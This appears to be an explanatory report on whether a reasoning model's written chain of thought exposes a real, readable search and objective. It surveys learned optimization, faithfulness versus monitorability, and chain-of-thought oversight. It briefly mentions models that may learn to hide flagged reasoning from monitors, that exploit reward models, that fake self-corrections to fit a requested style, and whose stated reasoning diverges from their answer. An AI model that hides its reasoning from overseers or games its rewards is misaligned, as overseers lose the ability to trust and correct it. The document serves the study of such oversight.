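# Does a reasoning model's chain of thought make its search inspectable?

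## What search, objective and reasoning trace mean here

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working before it answers. On a hard math problem, it may write thousands of words in which it proposes solutions, checks them and rejects those that fail, before giving one as its answer. This text is the model's reasoning trace, or trace for short. Much of the literature calls it the chain of thought.

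A trace of this kind looks like a search. A search that outsiders could read would be useful, because most of a neural network's computation happens in its activations, the long lists of numbers that pass from layer to layer, and nobody can read those directly. If the model does its searching in the text, a reader can see which options came up, why most of them failed and what the model was selecting for. The reader may learn very little if the text only resembles a search. It is hard to tell which is the case, partly because "search" and "objective" have clear meanings for a chess program but much less clear ones for a trained network.

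### Search with and without a separate evaluator

Search here means generating candidates, scoring them by some criterion and selecting among them by score. The criterion is the objective. The evaluator is whatever part of the system applies the objective to a candidate.

In a conventional chess engine these are separate pieces of software. One routine lists the legal moves, the replies to them and the replies to those. At the end of each line of play, an evaluation function gives the position a number. The engine then carries these numbers back up the tree, assuming each side picks its best option, and plays the move with the highest result. A programmer who wants an engine that rarely trades its queen can rewrite only the evaluation function. A separable objective is one that, like this function, can be identified apart from the candidate generator and changed while the rest of the search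 stays the same.

The strongest chess engines now evaluate positions with neural networks, but they still combine the network with a search over future moves. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network could play without that search. They had the engine Stockfish 16 annotate positions from ten million human games and trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the annotations. Their best system used what they call "no explicit search" and reached a blitz rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level, against human players on Lichess.

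That phrase needs a qualification, because the 2895 system still generates, scores and selects moves, though it looks only one move ahead. It runs the network once for every legal move, predicts the chance of winning after each and plays the move with the highest prediction. A variant trained by behavioural cloning (imitating Stockfish's chosen moves) contrasts more clearly with search. It takes in the position, gives a probability to each of 1,968 possible moves and plays the most probable. The probabilities are estimates of what Stockfish would play, and no component of the network is designed to evaluate positions. A trained mapping like this, from situation to action, is called a policy. A language model's policy maps the text so far to the next token (a word or piece of a word), and it need not contain any explicit search.

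Adding an external search still makes a large difference. In a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, the engine Leela Chess Zero had a rating of 2292 with its policy network alone and 2858 with 400 simulations of tree search.

### Whether a network can contain a search

A policy may, but need not, contain a search. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard formulation of this possibility. It defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of outputs, plans or similar elements for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". The definition concerns the system's internal structure rather than its behaviour. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it runs no search. Its designer did the searching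 earlier, when looking for a shape that would work.

The objective that training applies to a network is distinct from any objective the network has come to use in a search of its own, and the two can differ without anyone noticing. Suppose that developers reward an agent for reaching the doors in a maze, and that in training every door is red and nothing else is. An agent that searches for doors and an agent that searches for red things will behave identically in training, but if the doors are later painted blue, only the first will still search for them.

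Why would training produce an internal search at all? Hubinger and colleagues offer a toy model. Let $P$ be the total optimization that training can supply, $x$ the amount the trained network performs for itself on each new problem, $f(x)$ the training effort needed to build a network capable of that, and $N$ the number of problems that each need a different solution. Training then favours

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left( \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x \right).$$

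Training has to divide the optimization power left over from building the searcher among all $N$ problems, whereas the searcher can apply its full power $x$ to each one. Searching on the spot becomes more useful as the problems become more varied. "Risks from Learned Optimization" acknowledges that this model rests on many questionable simplifications, and that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists, so it would be hard to establish whether a given network is one.

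The best-known test case comes from chess. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested Leela's policy network, without its tree search, on 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker version did not. They overwrote its activations one board square at a time with activations from a slightly altered position. In one layer, overwriting the square where the player's own second move would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest reduction among squares with no special role averaged 0.55. A probe, which is a small classifier trained to read information from activations, identified that second move with 92% accuracy. Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles where look-ahead was likely, and they do not claim that the network looks ahead in every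 position.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the finding to positions up to seven moves ahead and found signs that the network processes several lines of play, with large differences between positions. This look-ahead is more than a set of reflexes, but still some way short of an explicitly represented objective. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) found puzzles where the correct move, sometimes an immediate checkmate, ranks first in the middle layers but not in the final output. The look-ahead works normally in these puzzles, but the late layers shift towards safer play. Steering the network against this shift recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. Finding a working look-ahead inside a network is therefore not enough to establish what decides the move.

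In *Searching for Search*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, NicholasKees and janus (2022) doubted that researchers would recognize search if they saw it. Textbook procedures generate candidate answers, evaluate them and refine them, but people often consider constraints on the answer instead. For example, someone planning a long journey may decide that it will involve a flight and a trip to the airport before comparing any complete itineraries. A network might work the same way, and a researcher looking for candidate answers would then find none.

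Transformers add further difficulties. Within a single forward pass, information moves only upward through a fixed number of layers, so the model can't run procedures with many sequential steps. If it needed an evaluator at several stages, it would have to learn a separate copy for each. Probes are also inconclusive, because they may respond to something that merely correlates with the feature of interest, or miss a feature that is present in a form they can't detect. NicholasKees and janus see some hope in retargetability. A general-purpose search must accept different targets, so the target ought to sit in a separate module, as an input to the rest.

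Search is hard to define. A definition broad enough to cover random trial with pruning, gradient descent and binary search will also cover almost any process that ends in a choice, even a thermostat choosing between "up" and "down". A narrower definition will miss unusual variants that training has produced. A network may also approximate search with many heuristics that propose or discard options, without a single objective. In that case, finding the search would not reveal a goal that anyone could change. Individual steps, such as evaluating or eliminating an option, may be easier to find than a whole search. A reasoning trace is attractive because it appears to put these steps into words.

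### How a model produces a trace and how training shapes it

The model takes the prompt and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats through the trace and then the answer. No routine in the loop lists candidates or calls a scoring function. If the text switches to a different approach partway through, that is because the model gave high probability to those words after everything before them. Because every later step takes the existing text as input, the trace lets the model save and recall intermediate results. Hubinger and colleagues listed this ability among the features that make a learned search more likely.

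*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes the training in unusual detail. The Chinese developer first trained a model called R1-Zero. For each question, it sampled 16 outputs, each with a reasoning trace and an answer. A rule-based reward checked the final answer by comparing a mathematical result with the known one or running a program against test cases. A second reward of equal weight checked only the format, chiefly that the reasoning sat between the designated tags. The algorithm made outputs that scored above the average for their question more probable and the others less probable. Apart from the format check, this is pure outcome reward, a training signal that depends on the final result and not on the reasoning steps.

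R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its responses grew longer and came to include checks, second thoughts and alternative approaches, none of which the developer had rewarded directly. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) compares the trace under such training to the model's activations, because training optimizes both only indirectly, through their contribution to a rewarded answer.

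The released R1 was trained differently, although people often describe it in the same terms. DeepSeek-AI first trained it on thousands of example traces in a conversational style. It then added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, a helpfulness reward based only on the final summary, and a safety reward based on the entire response, including the trace. Findings about R1's traces therefore don't necessarily show the effects of outcome reward alone.

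The reward also differs from the objective as defined above. The training process uses the reward to choose between whole outputs. If the trace contains a search, the objective is the criterion the model uses to sort its own candidates, and outcome training doesn't specify that criterion.

### Faithfulness and monitorability

People want a reasoning trace to have two properties, which they often conflate. Faithfulness is how well the trace describes the computation that produced the answer. Monitorability is how well a reader can use the trace to predict or detect some property of the model's behaviour.

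The term "faithfulness" is older than reasoning models. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) used it for how accurately an explanation reflects a model's true reasoning process, and distinguished it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation looks to people. They wanted researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because every explanation simplifies and a determined critic can always find a counterexample. In their hypothetical example of an explanation that is useful but not faithful, a system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights than without them, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

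Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, argue that nobody can measure faithfulness directly because nobody can yet fully interpret a network's computation as a process of reasoning. Monitorability is easier to test, but it depends on the monitor. They had a language model grade traces for legibility and for coverage, meaning whether the trace contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. Five reasoning models averaged above 95% on both, counting only correct answers to hard questions. A reader could nearly always follow those traces to the answer, but the grades don't measure whether the model reached it the same way.

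Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tried to show that faithfulness and monitorability can occur separately in practice. In one study, models looked for security flaws in code. Neutralising a direction in one model's activations that tracked the step "identifies a vulnerability" changed its verdict in 15 of 59 cases, against 5 to 11 for random directions, which is some evidence that the stated step corresponds to something at work inside the model. Yet a jury of three language models, given the code, the trace, the answer and a reference answer, graded that model's analyses correctly only 42% of the time, when always giving the most common grade would have scored 53%. In the other study, a monitor correctly told which answers had changed under a hint from an authority, but seven attempts to isolate a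 compact internal mechanism failed. The two studies illustrate the distinction better than they measure it, because the effect in the security study was only slightly larger than for random directions, and a rule that looked only at the final answer did as well as the monitor in the hint study.

The labels can also mislead, because a paper may define them differently. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) measures faithfulness by whether a trace helps an observer predict the model's answer to a similar question, and monitorability by whether a monitor can detect from the trace that some intervention changed the answer. Both measures test what a reader can infer, so by the definitions above both are closer to monitorability.

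### A trace from Countdown, and four tests

Countdown is a number puzzle: combine the given numbers, each at most once, to reach a target. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, trained a small language model on it with R1-Zero's recipe of an accuracy reward and a format reward. The training left the model with one very regular way of writing. Asked to make 28 from 20, 14 and 40, it announced that it would try different combinations and went through five, one to a line:

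| Candidate | Value the trace arrives at | Verdict in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| 40 − 14 − 20 | −10 | not 28 |
| 40 − 14 + 20 | 46 | not 28 |
| 40 + 14 − 20 | 34 | not 28 |
| 40 + 14 + 20 | 74 | not 28 |
| 40 × 14 / 20 | 28 | this works |

It then gave the last expression as its answer. The value in the top row should be 6, but the verdict holds either way.

Few traces look more like a search than this one. To count as an inspectable search, it should pass four tests. The arrangement of the tests is this report's own, though each test draws on the definitions above.

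1. The candidates appear in the text.
2. Their evaluation appears in the text.
3. The choice depends on what the text contains.
4. Someone can read the objective and change it separately from the rest of the search.

The trace shows the five candidate expressions but reveals less about how the model produced them. It doesn't explain why sums and differences come before products, and a reader cannot rule out that other combinations were represented in the activations and dropped without being written down.

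Every line also shows the evaluation, as a computed value and a verdict. That evaluation can still be faulty, as the top row shows, so an auditor would have to redo the sums. The words "not 28" also record only the result of a comparison. The network makes the comparison itself in its activations, where Lee and colleagues traced it to a handful of components.

Finding out whether the choice depends on the text requires an experiment, because reading alone cannot settle it. The experimenter changes the verdict on a line, or deletes the line, and lets the model continue from there. If the answer stays the same whatever the edit, the written search did not affect it, however orderly it looked. Leela's lost checkmates are a warning, because the right move was present but something else determined the choice.

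The objective, 28, is stated in the prompt, and anyone can replace it. With a target of 34, the same series of attempts should stop at the third line, and with 46, at the second. A model that behaved this way would have a separable objective, much as a chess engine does. But Countdown is a favourable case because the prompt contains the target, which is why Lee and colleagues chose it. They point out that most reasoning tasks don't provide one. A request for a convincing proof or a sensible database design contains no figure to check a draft against. The standard is then whatever the model has learned to count as convincing or sensible, and the model may apply it on every line of the trace without stating it.

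A system can pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, a model might write a trace that lists and grades every candidate after it has, in effect, already settled on its answer. Or its answer might depend on the written verdicts, but nobody could say what standard produced them. A chess engine that logs its analysis passes all four tests, because its programmers built it from separate parts. The behavioural-cloning network passes none of them. It goes from position to move in one pass, without producing any text in between.

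## The case that the trace is a search one can read

The most optimistic view of reasoning models is that they come close to a chess engine that logs its analysis. On this view, a model facing a hard problem has to do much of the work in its trace, because it cannot do all of it in its activations. The trace therefore contains the candidates the model considers and its evaluations of them, and later steps build on earlier ones. The goal is in the trace or the prompt.

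### The proposal to oversee written reasoning

This idea is older than reasoning models. By 2022, researchers had found that language models solved more logic and math problems when prompted to work step by step. In August of that year, Tamera Lanham proposed using those steps to supervise the models, which she called "externalized reasoning oversight". An automated monitor would scan the reasoning for deception, power-seeking and the like, and if it found any, block the output before anyone acted on it. This should give stronger assurance than checking outputs alone, since the monitor would also check how the model reached an acceptable-looking answer.

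Lanham's three conditions were tests of whether the written reasoning really produces the answer, models that pass those tests, and a way to oversee what the models write. Such tests are possible because experimenters can edit the text as well as read it. To make a model depend on its writing, she suggested giving it fewer layers, so that it could do less sequential work internally. She also warned that training a model against a monitor's judgments might teach it to hide the reasoning that the monitor flagged.

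Commenters objected that many decisions are easier to make than to explain, so a model that has to explain itself may lose out to one that doesn't. They also argued that rewarding correct conclusions might push the trace away from ordinary language, since the model would gain by packing more information into each word. A third objection was that even with a perfectly faithful trace, a plan can do great harm through a side effect the model never thinks about, and the overseer would have to work out that consequence without help from the trace.

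*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) found that models sometimes ignored their written reasoning, depending on the task and the size of the model.

A model may search in text because it can't do the same search as well in its activations. A one-day experiment posted to a forum illustrates this. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo were given several pairs, each with an index and a short list of digits, and had to find the pair whose index pointed to the largest digit. Given (2, [3, 2, 1]), (0, [2, 1, 3]) and (1, [2, 3, 1]), and counting positions from zero, the values are 1, 2 and 3, so the third pair is correct. Both models did much better when they could write out their working first. When they had to answer at once, GPT-4-turbo had some success if the instructions came before the pairs, which let it compute each value as the pair appeared, but neither model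 could do the task if the instructions came last.

That last failure is weak evidence about search, because GPT-4-turbo did almost as badly when computing a single value under the same conditions. Both models are also long out of date. The structural argument behind the experiment is less dated. A network that writes out its candidates can apply one scoring circuit to each in turn, so it doesn't need several copies of that circuit.

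Many alignment researchers had nevertheless expected explicit search to vanish from trained networks, because a good heuristic needs less computation than a search and training selects strongly for efficiency. After OpenAI released its o-series models, which reason at length before they answer, some forum commenters found this prediction ironic, since the field's most admired systems now seemed to be searching both in training and in use. This was partly guesswork, as OpenAI had not disclosed its training methods. People also disagreed about which kind of search had come back. Some who hoped to find search inside networks meant a search that works down from constraints, as in the example of the long journey, rather than one that generates candidates and discards most of them.

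### Turning a search tree into a string

A language model reads and writes a single line of text. A program can put a branching search into this form by recording every step in the order it happens, which researchers call linearizing the search. The program records its current state, each new state it generates, that state's score, any comparison with the goal, and any return to an earlier state. Labels on the states preserve the branching by showing which earlier state the search has returned to.

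Take a game of Countdown with the numbers 2, 3 and 8 and the target 10. To keep the tree small, suppose that the program considers only 8 − 2 and 8 − 3 as first moves, and then tries adding and multiplying the two numbers it has left. It scores each state by the distance between the sum of the remaining numbers and the target, so a low score is good. A depth-first search follows one branch to its end before it tries another:

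| What the search does | What the program writes |
|---|---|
| Visits the starting state | Node 0: 2, 3, 8. Target 10. |
| Generates and scores a state | Node 0.1: 8 − 2 = 6, leaving 3, 6. Score 1. |
| Generates and scores a state | Node 0.2: 8 − 3 = 5, leaving 2, 5. Score 3. |
| Selects the better score | Go to node 0.1. |
| Checks against the goal | 3 + 6 = 9, not 10. |
| Checks against the goal | 3 × 6 = 18, not 10. |
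| Backtracks | Go to node 0.2. |
| Checks against the goal | 2 + 5 = 7, not 10. |
| Checks against the goal | 2 × 5 = 10. Goal reached. |

An ordinary worked solution would contain only 8 − 3 = 5 and 2 × 5 = 10. The string also shows that the score was misleading, because the search followed it and first explored the branch with no solution.

If the program left out the two scores, the string would still read as a search, but nobody could tell why node 0.1 came first. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) chose to leave the scores out in *Stream of Search (SoS)*. Their strings show the current state, the goal, the moves, the goal checks and the backtracking, but leave the heuristic, the value of each state and the pruning implicit. In one example, with a target of 18 and the numbers 74, 24, 36 and 44, the solver generates five states and then visits the first, fifth, second, third and fourth,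 with no explanation of the order. Gandhi and colleagues expected that a model would be more likely to form its own abstract version of an operation if the text omitted it, and that training could then improve that version.

Searchformer, another model from 2024, learned from more explicit strings. The survey *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes it as a planner that imitates and improves on A\*, a standard search algorithm. Gandhi and colleagues note that its training strings include the heuristic values.

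### Learning from the strings

A model learns from these strings by ordinary next-token prediction. If the training strings usually return to an earlier node after a branch fails, the model learns to give high probability to a return at that point. After training, the model itself produces the moves, the arithmetic and the verdicts, without the search program.

To test this, Gandhi and colleagues generated 500,000 Countdown searches with 12 strategies, which combined breadth-first or depth-first search with simple heuristics. Only 57% of the searches reached the target. They trained a small transformer with 250 million parameters on all the searches, including the failed ones, and an identical network on 500,000 clean solutions. On new sets of numbers, the network trained on searches solved 51.27% of problems, while the network trained on clean solutions solved 25.73%. The search-trained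 network had far fewer correct solutions in its training data, so its advantage must have come from training on the search process.

The model did slightly worse than the average of the programs it had learned from, although those programs had their arithmetic done for them. The states it visited overlapped most with those of one depth-first strategy, with a score of 0.57 out of a possible 1, so it was not simply copying one of the programs.

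Gandhi and colleagues then improved the model with two methods. With STaR, they had the model write new searches and trained it on the ones that reached the target. Three rounds raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points. The other method, a form of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct and short searches, added about 6 points. The improved models solved roughly 36% of a set of training problems that the strategy originally assigned to them had failed to solve, and about 4% of a harder set that none of the 12 strategies could solve. They also made fewer arithmetic errors. These results are encouraging for anyone who hopes to read a model's search, because rewarding results improved the search while it still took place in the text.

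However, the strings don't always record a search that happened. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) describes a method that inserts steps from a known optimal solution into a failed search, so the result reads as if the search had found them. This may be an effective way to teach, but it also teaches the model to present steps the method supplied as discoveries.

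### From puzzles to mathematics

Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, extended the approach from puzzles to mathematical reasoning. They start from the observation that textbooks print solutions and leave out how anyone found them. Their example is a problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad about a line that rotates around a set of points. The solution takes only a few sentences, yet very few of the more than 600 contestants found it. Most tried standard approaches that led nowhere, and the opening step of the solution makes sense only to someone who already knows the rest. Xiang and colleagues represent the way such solutions come about as

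$$q \to z_1 \to \dots \to z_K \to (s_1, \dots, s_n, a),$$

where $q$ is the question, the $s_i$ are the steps of the printed solution and $a$ is the answer. The $z_i$ are the thoughts that the author of the solution left out, such as experiments and dead ends. They call this missing sequence the Meta Chain-of-Thought and propose training models to write it.

Their plan has two stages. The model first learns from linearized searches. To produce these, a program builds a tree of partial solutions and estimates the value of each one by having a model complete it 128 times and counting how often the answer is right. This is expensive, as a single tree can take 20 million tokens and cost about $100. The second stage is reinforcement learning with the objective

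$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[ r^*(S, q) - \beta \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(z_{t+1} \mid Z_t, q) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z_{t+1} \mid Z_t, q)\big) \right].$$

Here $r^*$ rewards a correct final solution $S$, and $Z_t$ is the question together with the thoughts written so far. The second term penalizes the model $\pi_\theta$ for drifting from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the one from the first stage, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Xiang and colleagues, who proposed this plan, say the penalty isn't strictly necessary but is probably needed to keep the reasoning stable and interpretable, so even they did not count on the outcome reward to keep the search readable.

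They were also cautious about what training had achieved so far. Models that search in text used computation more efficiently, but the evidence that they discovered new ways of reasoning was weak. Even after reinforcement learning, the Countdown model only roughly matched the symbolic programs.

Shen, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Satori*, applied a similar two-stage recipe to a model with seven billion parameters. A small amount of fine-tuning taught it a format in which it can continue, reflect on its work or try a different strategy. Large-scale reinforcement learning then improved its use of the format. They call this "autoregressive" search, meaning that a single model searches as it writes, with no external verifier to guide it. They report state-of-the-art results on mathematical benchmarks and good performance on other kinds of task. This suggests that the approach works outside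 toy puzzles, though benchmark scores cannot show whether the written reflections improved the answers.

### Search-like behaviour in real traces

As far as anyone outside the companies knows, most reasoning models did not learn from the output of a search program, so the case for reading their traces as searches rests on what the traces contain. Xiang and colleagues examined traces from OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on one math problem. All three models returned to earlier points and repeated themselves, much as the linearized searches did. R1 often checked its work. Gemini tended to attempt a whole solution and then start again, in one case after solving the problem.

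Xiang and colleagues suspected that the developers had trained these models on examples of search, and thought reinforcement learning alone was unlikely to produce such behaviour. They didn't claim that the models run a tree search when they answer. DeepSeek's account of R1-Zero, which appeared later the same month, counts against their suspicion about the training, since checks and second thoughts became common in that model's output without any such examples.

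Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, looked for similar behaviour on a much larger scale. They gave 8,262 problems to R1, to another reasoning model called QwQ-32B, and to ordinary models built from the same base models. Another language model then labelled the traces for signs of an internal conversation, such as asking and answering questions or shifting perspective. After adjustment for length, R1's traces contained questions and answers more often than its ordinary counterpart's, by 34.5 percentage points, and shifts of perspective more often by 21.3 points. These behaviours were more common on harder problems, as one would expect if the model searches when it needs to.

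Kim and colleagues also offer evidence that the behaviour contributes to success. When they amplified a feature associated with expressing surprise in conversation in the activations of a smaller version of R1, the model's answers became more accurate. In another experiment, small models began to question themselves and change perspective even though they were rewarded only for accuracy and correct format. Models first trained on dialogue-like reasoning improved faster than those first trained on monologues. These interventions are better evidence than counting, but they concern a conversational style that only partly overlaps with search.

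*ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of such behaviour. Lee and colleagues split 1,260 traces from five models into steps and labelled both the steps and the connections between them. The labels cover backtracking, verification and subgoal setting, in which a broad plan leads to a narrower one. Earlier work, such as *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025), had concentrated on checks of a whole solution after the model has reached a first answer. Lee and colleagues found an average of 6.1 such checks per trace, most of which, according to other studies, only restate the answer. They also found an average of 19.1 local checks per trace, where the model notices a possible error and addresses it within a few steps. When a local check corrected a step, the new version was more likely to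 be right than the original, and much more likely to feed into a correct final answer, as one would expect if backtracking works.

But a label describes what a sentence appears to do, and the sentence may do something else or nothing. Lee and colleagues compared the structure of the text with measurements of how strongly one step causally influenced another, and the two did not match. A step that reads as a check on an earlier line may therefore depend little on it.

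Models can also write sentences that describe a search when a prompt asks for them. Xiang and colleagues prompted ordinary models to reflect, backtrack and verify. With the most elaborate prompt, 25.67% of Llama 3.1 70B's solutions contained an admission of error or an expression of doubt, compared with fewer than 0.5% of any model's solutions under basic prompts. Accuracy did not reliably improve, and solutions with self-corrections were more likely to be wrong, perhaps partly because hard problems lead to both doubt and error. But the elaborate prompt also doubled the length of solutions to the easiest problems without making them more accurate, and Xiang and colleagues suspected that models were sometimes faking mistakes to match the requested style.

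They also print a case in which R1 reached the correct result, 448, in its trace but gave 1792 as its final answer.

### Where the position finds the objective

If the search takes place in the text, its objective should also appear in the text or in the prompt. This is true of Countdown, where the target is in the prompt and the strings in *Stream of Search* repeat it alongside every state.

Tasks without a numerical target can also produce written standards. Kim and colleagues describe a trace in which R1 rewrites a sentence. It rejects one draft for adding "deep-seated", which is not in the original, and explains, "We should avoid adding new ideas." Later it chooses "hurled" because "cast" may be less forceful than "flung". A reader can see that the model is trying to preserve both the content and the force of the sentence, and can check both aims against the user's request. If the user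 had asked for a gentler sentence, preserving the force would be a visible mistake. If the user said that new ideas were welcome, the objection to "deep-seated" should disappear. A model that did this would have something close to a separable objective, written in plain English.

The strings in *Stream of Search* repeat the target but never include the criterion the model uses to choose between unfinished states. That criterion changed during training. After both kinds of improvement, the models visited more of the states favoured by a heuristic based on the factors of the target. This change did not appear in the text, so Gandhi and colleagues found it by comparing the models' searches with those of the symbolic programs.

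Leaving the ranking of options out of the trace does little harm in Countdown, because every valid route to 18 is equally good and anyone can verify the result. In a task such as planning a hospital's budget, no simple check can show that a plan has succeeded, so the ranking largely determines the outcome. Supporters can reply that models should write their rankings down. Xiang and colleagues suggest that having a model state its certainty or estimated progress could help with interpretability, and Gandhi and colleagues list having the model explicitly evaluate states as a possible extension. An auditor could then read a score for every option, but would still need to test whether changing a score changes the choice.

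## The case that outcome training fuses search and objective again

Sceptics doubt that a written score would help an auditor much, because the policy that writes the candidates would also write the score. A reasoning model uses one set of weights to write its candidates, its verdicts and its decision to stop. Outcome training adjusts all three together, based on whether the final answer was right. If accuracy improves, the model may have become better at judging candidates, or it may now propose the right one first and approve whatever it proposes, and both changes earn the same reward. On this view, a reasoning model has no separate evaluation function that someone could rewrite, as a chess engine does.

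### Whether o1 needed a search program

When OpenAI released o1 in 2024, many observers believed it ran some kind of hidden search. Nathan Lambert, who had worked on the open model Tülu 3, at first thought so too. He supposed that OpenAI rewarded individual reasoning steps in training, and that a verifier compared possible next steps when o1 was in use. Later that year, in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, he argued that o1 could have been built without either.

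OpenAI published a graph in which o1's accuracy rose with the computation it used to answer, as it would if someone were widening a search. Lambert pointed out that a model with no setting for widening a search could produce the same graph. Researchers could sample many answers to each question, group them by length and plot each group's accuracy. If longer traces were right more often, the curve would rise.

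In his account, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers contributed the most. This training is itself a kind of search, since it tries many outputs and makes the ones that score well more likely, but it happens before anyone uses the model and doesn't need a search tree. When Lambert's team ran outcome-only training on Tülu 3 for much longer than was useful, the model began to write phrases like "wait, let me check that" several times in one trace.

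Lambert suspected that OpenAI supplemented outcome rewards by using language models to find where a failed trace went wrong and write a better next step, which he called "in spirit very close to process rewards". One commenter added that developers could run a search during training and rewrite the result as a single trace that starts with a worse answer and turns to a better one. A model trained on such traces would get its habits from a search program without needing to run one when used.

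OpenAI has not settled the matter, but *DeepSeek-R1* shows that the simpler method can work. R1-Zero used no tree search and no rewards for individual reasoning steps. For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek-AI avoided neural reward models, both for steps and for whole answers, because it had found that models learn to exploit them in large-scale training. It also excluded mathematical proofs from the training data because their correctness is hard to determine. Training ran for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions in each. During training, the model's use of the word "wait" rose suddenly.

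R1-Zero's habit of checking its work may have come from its base model's training data. DeepSeek-AI says the base model had probably seen a good deal of written reasoning, including web pages with answers from OpenAI's models. Reinforcement learning could then strengthen the kinds of reasoning that helped.

The released R1 gives sceptics a more direct argument, because part of what looks like deliberation in it is an editorial choice. R1-Zero generated the original versions of the conversational example traces used in R1's training. Human annotators rewrote some of them to read more naturally, a language model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. The rewritten traces used "I" where R1-Zero had tended to use "we" or avoid the first person. DeepSeek-AI warns that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and that the vivid reasoning patterns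 "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics". An intermediate version trained on these traces scored 59.0% on the 2024 AIME, against R1-Zero's 77.9%, and later training raised the score to 79.8%.

### How the reward reaches a single step

The algorithm behind both models is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) calls it the dominant algorithm for training on checkable answers. From the rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$ of the $G$ outputs to one question, GRPO computes an advantage for each output:

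$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

The sign of the advantage decides whether training makes the output more or less probable, and its size decides how strongly.

Suppose a model writes four traces for one problem and two of them end in the right answer, so the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is also 0.5. The advantages are therefore +1, +1, −1 and −1. Every token in a trace gets that trace's advantage, whatever the token contributed:

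| Trace | What its check does | Reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catches a slip, and the answer comes out right | 1 | +1 |
| B | Repeats a correct result and changes nothing | 1 | +1 |
| C | Catches a slip, but a later mistake spoils the answer | 0 | −1 |
| D | Repeats a wrong result and approves it | 0 | −1 |

Outcome training reinforces the real check in trace A and the decorative one in trace B equally, and it penalizes the real check in trace C as much as the empty one in trace D.

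Developers can reward each reasoning step separately. *DeepSeekMath* includes a variant in which a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized rewards for the steps that end after it. An earlier comparison, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), found that reward models trained on feedback on each step were clearly better at picking out correct solutions than those trained on outcomes. It also identified the main weakness of checking only final answers, which is that some solutions reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. But step rewards usually require a learned judge, which DeepSeek-AI avoided for the reason already given.

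The uniform advantage assigns credit more finely when traces begin identically. Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, proved that GRPO then scores the shared opening by the average reward of the traces that contain it. If traces A, B and C above had the same first sentence, that sentence would get two pushes of +1 and one of −1, or +1/3 on average. This average is in effect an estimate of how often the sentence leads to a right answer. If two traces were identical until one of them ran a check, comparing their rewards would give some evidence about the check's effect.

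Sullivan and Koller found some overlap in all but 12 of 6,700 groups of six traces, and in every group of 36. But their model had only 1.5 billion parameters, and a group counts as overlapping even if only a few opening tokens match. Once two traces differ by a single token, each has its own value for all the remaining tokens. In a trace of many thousands of tokens, a lot of checking will come after the traces diverge.

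Training also stops distinguishing between traces when they all earn the same reward, because every advantage is then zero. *VeriGate* (2026) treats this as a problem for hard questions, where every attempt fails and the model learns nothing. It also happens on easy questions once the model always gets the answer right, so the outcome reward no longer trains it to drop an empty or mistaken step.

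### Why a policy does not reveal its objective

Even if the model has no separate evaluator, an auditor might hope to work out the objective from the choices it makes. There is an idealized case in which this seems possible. Call the text so far $s$ and a possible next token $a$. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the value of writing that token and continuing optimally, and let $V(s)$ be the value of the text before the choice. A "soft-optimal" policy prefers better tokens but still gives the others some probability, and it satisfies

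$$\log \pi(a \mid s) = \frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\tau}, \qquad V(s) = \tau \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the policy prefers the better tokens. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) use this identity to motivate looking for value estimates inside networks, and they make clear that it isn't a proof about real models.

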